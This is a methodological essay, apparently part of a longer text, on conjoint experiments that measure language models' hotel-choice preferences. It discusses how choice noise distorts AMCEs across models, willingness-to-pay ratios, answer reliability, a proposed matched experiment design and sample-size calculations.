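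### What a tester must specify

Before calling a result distorted, a tester must specify the deployment that the result is supposed to describe, including who uses the model, what task it performs and which options it is usually given. Even the same model may need separate estimates for recommending hotels in a travel article and booking rooms for a company.

The tester must also specify what information the model receives there. In the test by Reusens and colleagues, for example, the hotel club was worth about twice as much to the models when the prompt explained its services. The higher value is more relevant if the booking site also explains them, and the lower one if it lists only "club access".

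The same is true of people. In another experiment that de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed, respondents always saw a candidate's party but only some of nine other facts. Belonging to the respondent's own party was worth 62 points when each of the other facts had a 20 per cent chance of appearing, and 38 points when each had an 80 per cent chance. Most of the difference came from the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending, which respondents probably guessed from the party when they weren't shown. Neither estimate is wrong, because some voters know much more about the candidates than others.

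Finally, the tester must specify the kind of decision. A booking assistant may have to pick one room from a list, decide whether any room is good enough, or ask the user for more information. A forced choice between two rooms can't show how often the assistant would reject both.

Once these details are settled, a tester can compare the model's answers in the test with its choices in the deployment. This is much easier than it was in Switzerland, because the tester can run the same model in a copy of the booking software and randomise the rooms the model finds there.

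## How can the same test be matched across models?

Showing several models the same profiles in the same words removes many differences between tests, but it doesn't make the models' average marginal component effects (AMCEs) comparable. A model that chooses consistently usually has larger AMCEs than one that makes the same trade-offs but answers less consistently. Ratios of logit coefficients are a better basis for comparison, but estimating them well takes more close decisions, and more tasks, than most tests contain.

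### Twelve models and the same five hotels

The hotel audit by Baig and colleagues is a good case to examine, despite its commercial connection, because the team matched the tasks closely. They gave every model, from small open ones such as Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Opus 4.8, the same 3,024 sets of five hotels. They randomised seven attributes: guest rating, number of reviews, date of the latest review, whether managers reply to reviews, chain membership, price and an eco-certificate. Two of the three researchers, Baig and Ali, disclose that they are affiliated with Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also supplied the computing resources.

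All twelve models favoured higher ratings and lower prices, but they differed widely on the eco-certificate. It raised the chance of a recommendation by 0.2 percentage points in one model and 29.9 in another. Some of this gap may be due to choice noise, since an AMCE depends on how consistently a model chooses as well as on its trade-offs. Checking this would require each model's trade-off between the certificate and price, but the audit reports dollar values only for the whole panel and for each kind of traveller.

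The models also differed in how much the order of the hotels mattered. Most were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. A bias like this reduces the measured effects of the hotels' attributes. If a model picks the first hotel in 26 per cent of tasks regardless of the descriptions, and otherwise chooses on merit, its AMCEs for rating, price and the certificate will all be 26 per cent smaller than those of an unbiased model with the same preferences.

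Changing how the question was presented made little difference on average. When Baig and colleagues rewrote the hotel cards as search results, no AMCE moved by more than 1.3 points, and asking for the reason before the choice moved none by more than 0.8. Across nine phrasings of the request, the standard deviation of each AMCE was at most 1.5 points. These figures pool all the models in the panel, so opposite shifts in two models would cancel out. The search-result version used only 297 sets of hotels. By the audit's power calculation, that is enough to detect a certificate effect of about 6 points in a single model, but not a small change in that effect. The team also reversed the order of the lines on the cards to test whether the rating counts for more because it is near the top, but they don't report the result.

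The cards mentioned the certificate only if the hotel had it, so certified hotels had one more line than the others. The extra line by itself probably didn't matter, because the line about managers' replies also appeared on only some cards and changed the chance of a recommendation by just 0.1 points.

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero changed the scale of the logit coefficients, but the AMCE of the top rating divided by that of the highest price stayed almost the same, at −1.07 and −1.06. This is only weak evidence that noise doesn't matter, because most of the models had little randomness to remove. Baig and colleagues gave eleven of them 108 sets of hotels five times each, with a different random seed each time, and eight gave the same answer all five times in every set. Lowering the temperature could hardly change the answers of those eight.

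### Why the same trade-offs can produce different AMCEs

A logit coefficient depends on choice noise as well as on the attribute's weight. If *w* is the weight and *s* the size of the noise, the coefficient is

$$\beta_k = \frac{w_k}{s}$$

In a 1993 article on the scale of logit models, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere wrote that before concluding that two groups have different preferences, a researcher should check whether multiplying all of one group's coefficients by the same number makes them match the other group's.

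Baig and colleagues cite that article when they argue that AMCEs are comparable across models but raw coefficients aren't. They are right about the coefficients, but the size of an AMCE still depends on the noise, even though its units are fixed because it is a change in probability.

Suppose two models choose between rooms that can differ only in their view. In half the tasks, one room has a harbour view and the other a city view, and in the rest the rooms are identical. The harbour view has a coefficient of 1 for Model A and 3 for Model B, only because B's answers are less noisy. When the views differ, A picks the harbour room 73.1 per cent of the time and B picks it 95.3 per cent. The AMCE is that share minus one half, or 0.231 for A and 0.453 for B, which makes B's preference for the harbour view appear almost twice as strong as A's.

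A researcher can't correct for this by multiplying all the AMCEs by one number. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which deals with models of social networks, gives an approximate formula for a small improvement Δ*f* in an option's score:

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\frac{\Delta f}{s}$$

Here *p* is the probability of choosing the option before the improvement. More noise makes the last term smaller, but in a choice between two options it also moves *p* towards one half, where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest. How much these effects offset each other depends on how close the decision was, which differs between attributes.

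The distortion therefore also affects comparisons between attributes. Suppose the rooms can also differ in price by HK$800, and this difference has four times the weight of the view for both models. Each attribute has two equally likely levels.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit coefficients of view and higher price | 1 and −4 | 3 and −12 |
| AMCE of the view | 12.6 | 22.6 |
| AMCE of the higher price | −47.7 | −50.0 |
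| Value of the view from the coefficients | HK$200 | HK$200 |
| Value of the view from the AMCEs | HK$211 | HK$362 |

Less noise can even make an AMCE smaller. If the two rooms always differ in price, the view's AMCE is 2.0 points for Model A but less than 0.01 for Model B, the less noisy model, because the view almost never outweighs the price in B's choices.

Whether AMCEs can be compared across models therefore depends on the question. A hotel owner can use them to compare how much a certificate raises the chance that each model will recommend the hotel, but a researcher can't use them to determine which model values the environment more.

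Another weakness of the audit's dollar values is that they depend on the price range used to calculate them. An extra $60 a night lowered the chance of a recommendation by 21.4 percentage points, but the next $60 lowered it by only 8.7. Baig and colleagues averaged the drop over the full $120, which makes the certificate worth $46 a night. Using only the first $60 would make it worth $33.

### What a ratio can and can't fix

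A researcher can fix the price coefficient at −1 and estimate the scale, instead of dividing one logit coefficient by another to remove the noise. According to *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), the remaining coefficients are then valuations in money. This makes it easy to test whether two models' valuations differ, as long as price affects their choices.

The ratio of the coefficients is useful even when the cause of a difference between models is unclear. Suppose the view and the higher price have coefficients of 1 and −2 in one model and 3 and −2 in another. The second model may put three times as much weight on the view, or it may have a third of the noise and put a third as much weight on the price. In both cases, it would give up three times as much money for the view as the first model would.

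Economists have tried to estimate noise and preferences separately. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a version of the logit model for two groups that have the same preferences but different amounts of noise. They also repeat a warning that when both can vary, a researcher may mistake a difference in preferences for a difference in noise.

Occasional random answers can distort the ratios between a model's coefficients. Suppose the coefficients are 4 for price and 1 for the view, but the model answers at random in 5 per cent of tasks. When the rooms differ only in price, it picks the cheaper one 95.8 per cent of the time instead of 98.2, which lowers the apparent coefficient to 3.1. The view's apparent coefficient falls only to 0.94, so price seems to matter 3.3 times as much as the view instead of four times. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*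 accounts for this by estimating a rate of random answers alongside the ordinary noise. To help distinguish the two, the researchers repeated 100 of their 500 scenarios ten times each.

A very consistent model causes the opposite problem, perfect separation, in which the estimated coefficients grow without limit. Baig and colleagues planned to correct for this at temperature zero with Firth's method, which penalises large coefficients. This keeps the estimates finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty and the amount of data.

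The choices still put limits on the ratio. If the model chooses the view at a premium of HK$300 but not at HK$500, the view is worth between those amounts, and testing a premium of HK$400 narrows the range. A researcher can compare such ranges across models. But the test needs many price gaps near the point where a model's choice switches, and that point may differ between models.

Perfect separation is less common than one might expect when a model gives identical answers to repeated questions. Reusens and colleagues point out that at temperature zero, the noise in a logit model represents differences between dilemmas that the attributes don't capture. In the audit, for example, the hotels' invented names had a small but detectable effect on the choices.

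Models at the same temperature can still differ in how noisy they are, because a preference can affect the log-odds more strongly in one model than in another. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by measuring a model's attitude to risk as the ratio of two coefficients. They keep the temperature at 1 throughout, because changing it only multiplies all of a model's coefficients by the same number.

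### How noisy are people's answers?

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured answer noise by repeating eight published studies with new respondents. After five tasks, they showed each person the first task again with the positions of the two profiles swapped. People picked the same profile 77 per cent of the time on average, and between 73.0 and 80.7 per cent in each study. Random choices would match 50 per cent of the time. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

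Clayton and colleagues assume that with probability τ a respondent names the profile they like less. Two answers to the same task agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$\text{IRR} = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$$

Agreement of 77 per cent implies that τ is about 0.13. Such errors multiply every AMCE by 1 − 2τ, so dividing an AMCE by 1 − 2τ corrects it. With this correction, an AMCE of 10 points becomes 13.6.

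The correction can reverse a comparison between groups. For example, an AMCE of 20 points in a group with 73 per cent agreement would rise to 29.5, while one of 22 points in a group with 80.7 per cent agreement would rise only to 28.1. When Clayton and colleagues corrected subgroups separately, about 5 per cent of the differences changed sign.

Clayton and colleagues found no systematic link between agreement and the complexity of the profiles, including the number of attributes. This counts somewhat against the idea that people's effects shrink in longer tests because their answers become noisier, although they didn't rerun the long hotel and candidate experiments.

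The same correction is less suitable for language models. It works for Models A and B when their rooms can differ only in the view. In the tasks where the views differ, A would repeat its answer 61 per cent of the time and B 91 per cent, and both corrected AMCEs are 50 points. Once price also varies, most of A's errors occur in close decisions, and the correction gives A an AMCE of 15.2 points for the view and 57.9 for price. Without noise, the figures would be 25 and 50. Clayton and colleagues found no sign that people made more errors when profiles were similar. Models probably do make more errors in such cases, since Buchanan and Foster found that the order of the options mattered most when two investments had nearly equal value.

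This method would also apply no correction to a model that gives the same answer each time a task is repeated, even if its choices depended on the hotels' names or the phrasing of the request. To measure the model's reliability, a researcher has to repeat the task with a different order, name or wording.

### How much do results vary between models?

The six studies that Hung and colleagues reran with simulated respondents were among these eight. To see how far the results depended on the model, they measured how much each AMCE varied across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their stability ratio is

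$$R = \frac{\text{standard deviation between models}}{\text{typical standard error of one model's estimate}}$$

after removing the variation that sampling error would produce. If the typical standard error is 1.5 points and *R* is 2, the models' true AMCEs have a standard deviation of about 3 points. In all six studies, many of the estimates had ratios above 1, and some were far above it. Changing the temperature of a given model mattered much less, and in a study of women in politics its median ratio was close to zero.

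This is good evidence that a result from one model may not hold for another, even with matched prompts. But the ratio *R* also rises with the number of tasks, because more tasks reduce the standard error even when the models are no further apart. Some of the variation may also come from differences in decisiveness, since Hung and colleagues compared AMCEs. The small effect of temperature doesn't rule this out, because one model can be more decisive than another at every temperature.

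### A matched experiment

A better experiment would vary the number of attributes and the contrast between levels at the same time, and give every model the same tasks. The core attributes could be the view, club access, guest rating and price. Each pair of rooms would appear in three versions.

| Version | Attributes that can differ between the rooms | Attributes that are the same in both rooms |
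|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 core attributes | none |
| Padded | 4 core attributes | 8 added attributes |
| Long | 4 core and 8 added attributes | none |

The padded and long versions have about the same amount of text, so a difference between their results must come from the added attributes, which differ between the rooms only in the long version. Comparing the short and padded versions shows the effect of printing those attributes at all, including any masking they remove.

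To vary contrast, half the tasks would use guest ratings from 4.2 to 4.5 and the other half ratings from 3.6 to 4.8. Both ranges should have four levels, so that the number of levels doesn't change as well. If a rating point counts for less in the wider range, the reason may be that improvements at one end of the scale affect the model's choices less. The dollar value of the view is a cleaner test, because a nonlinear response to ratings shouldn't affect it.

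The researcher should randomly draw several sets of eight added attributes from a large pool. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of one unusual attribute, such as free breakfast, for the effect of showing more attributes. They should randomise the order of the lines, and use the same order for both rooms and for every model. Each level of an attribute should take about the same number of words, so the researcher should write "no club access" instead of leaving the line out.

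The prompt, the type of access and the amount of reasoning allowed should be the same for every model, since Won and colleagues found that the last two can change a model's answers. Every pair should appear in both orders. The labels should also swap independently of position, because a model may favour the letter A rather than the room listed first. Baig and colleagues planned to separate these two biases using the probabilities of the letters, but none of the models returned usable ones.

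A further arm could let the models answer "equal" or "depends" for a sample of the same pairs. If a model's forced choices follow the order of the rooms mainly on pairs it calls "equal" when allowed to, the order effect probably reflects weak preferences. Repeating perhaps a tenth of the tasks several times would also measure how much the models' answers vary at random.

One logit model can then cover all the versions. Leaving out the terms for the short version, it is, for each language model,

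$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(A) = c + \sum_k\big(\beta_k + \lambda_k L + \kappa_k W + \phi_k LW\big)\Delta x_k + \sum_j \gamma_j\,\Delta z_j$$

*L* is 1 in the long version, and *W* is 1 when the ratings have the wide range. Δ*x* is the difference between the rooms on a core attribute, and Δ*z* is the difference on an added attribute. The position effect *c* should be allowed to differ between versions.

In the long version with narrow ratings, the coefficients for the view and the price are each β + λ, with separate values of β and λ for each attribute. The ratio of these sums gives the value of the view, and comparing it with the ratio of the two βs in the padded version shows whether the trade-off has changed. The researcher can then check whether the percentage change is the same in every language model. If all the coefficients shrink by the same proportion, the percentage change is zero, regardless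 of the amount of noise.

### How many tasks would it take?

Five percentage points is a reasonable change to look for because it is the median AMCE in a review of 15 highly cited forced-choice experiments. Hung and colleagues use that median as their benchmark.

With *T* tasks, about *T* rooms have a harbour view and *T* have a city view. If the model picks each kind roughly half the time, the variance of each share is about 0.25/*T*, so the variance of the AMCE is about 0.5/*T*. The two rooms in a task aren't independent, because the model picks exactly one of them. This increases the variance when their views differ and reduces it when their views match, and the two effects cancel.

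The change in an AMCE between two conditions has twice the variance, or 1/*T*. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the change must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For five points, this gives

$$T = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}100$$

tasks per condition. With six conditions and both orders, each model would answer about 37,000 questions. Detecting a five-point difference between two models' changes would take twice as many tasks, because it combines the uncertainty of both.

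The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so the tasks must be distinct. Hung and colleagues dropped a plan to enlarge their simulated sample because it would mostly have repeated the same prompts. Four attributes with two levels each give only 16 possible rooms and 120 different pairs. Using four guest ratings and eight prices, instead of two of each, raises the number of pairs to 8,128.

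Answers can also depend on each other if many tasks share the same added attributes. Suppose the true change in the AMCE varies between sets of added attributes with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 5 sets, the chance of detecting an average change of 5 points falls from 80 to about 60 per cent. Spreading the same number of tasks over 20 sets raises it to about 74 per cent.

A five-point change in an AMCE is also easier to detect than a change in trade-offs. For the equal-weights guest, going from four attributes to 12 lowers the AMCE from 27 to 16 points with no change in preferences. If every attribute has two levels and a coefficient of 1, 3,100 tasks per condition can reliably detect a change in the ratio between two coefficients only if it is about 43 per cent or more. Detecting a 20 per cent change would take about 12,000 tasks per condition. A researcher who wants to compare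 preferences should therefore choose a sample size large enough to detect changes in the ratio.

Because extra answers from a model are cheap, a researcher may be tempted to keep adding tasks until a result becomes significant. Molitor and colleagues simulated this in a conjoint experiment with no real effects, checking the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary significance tests found a false effect in about 35 per cent of the simulations. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the number of tasks beforehand or by using a method designed for repeated checks. Molitor and colleagues' method kept the rate of false effects below 5 per cent.
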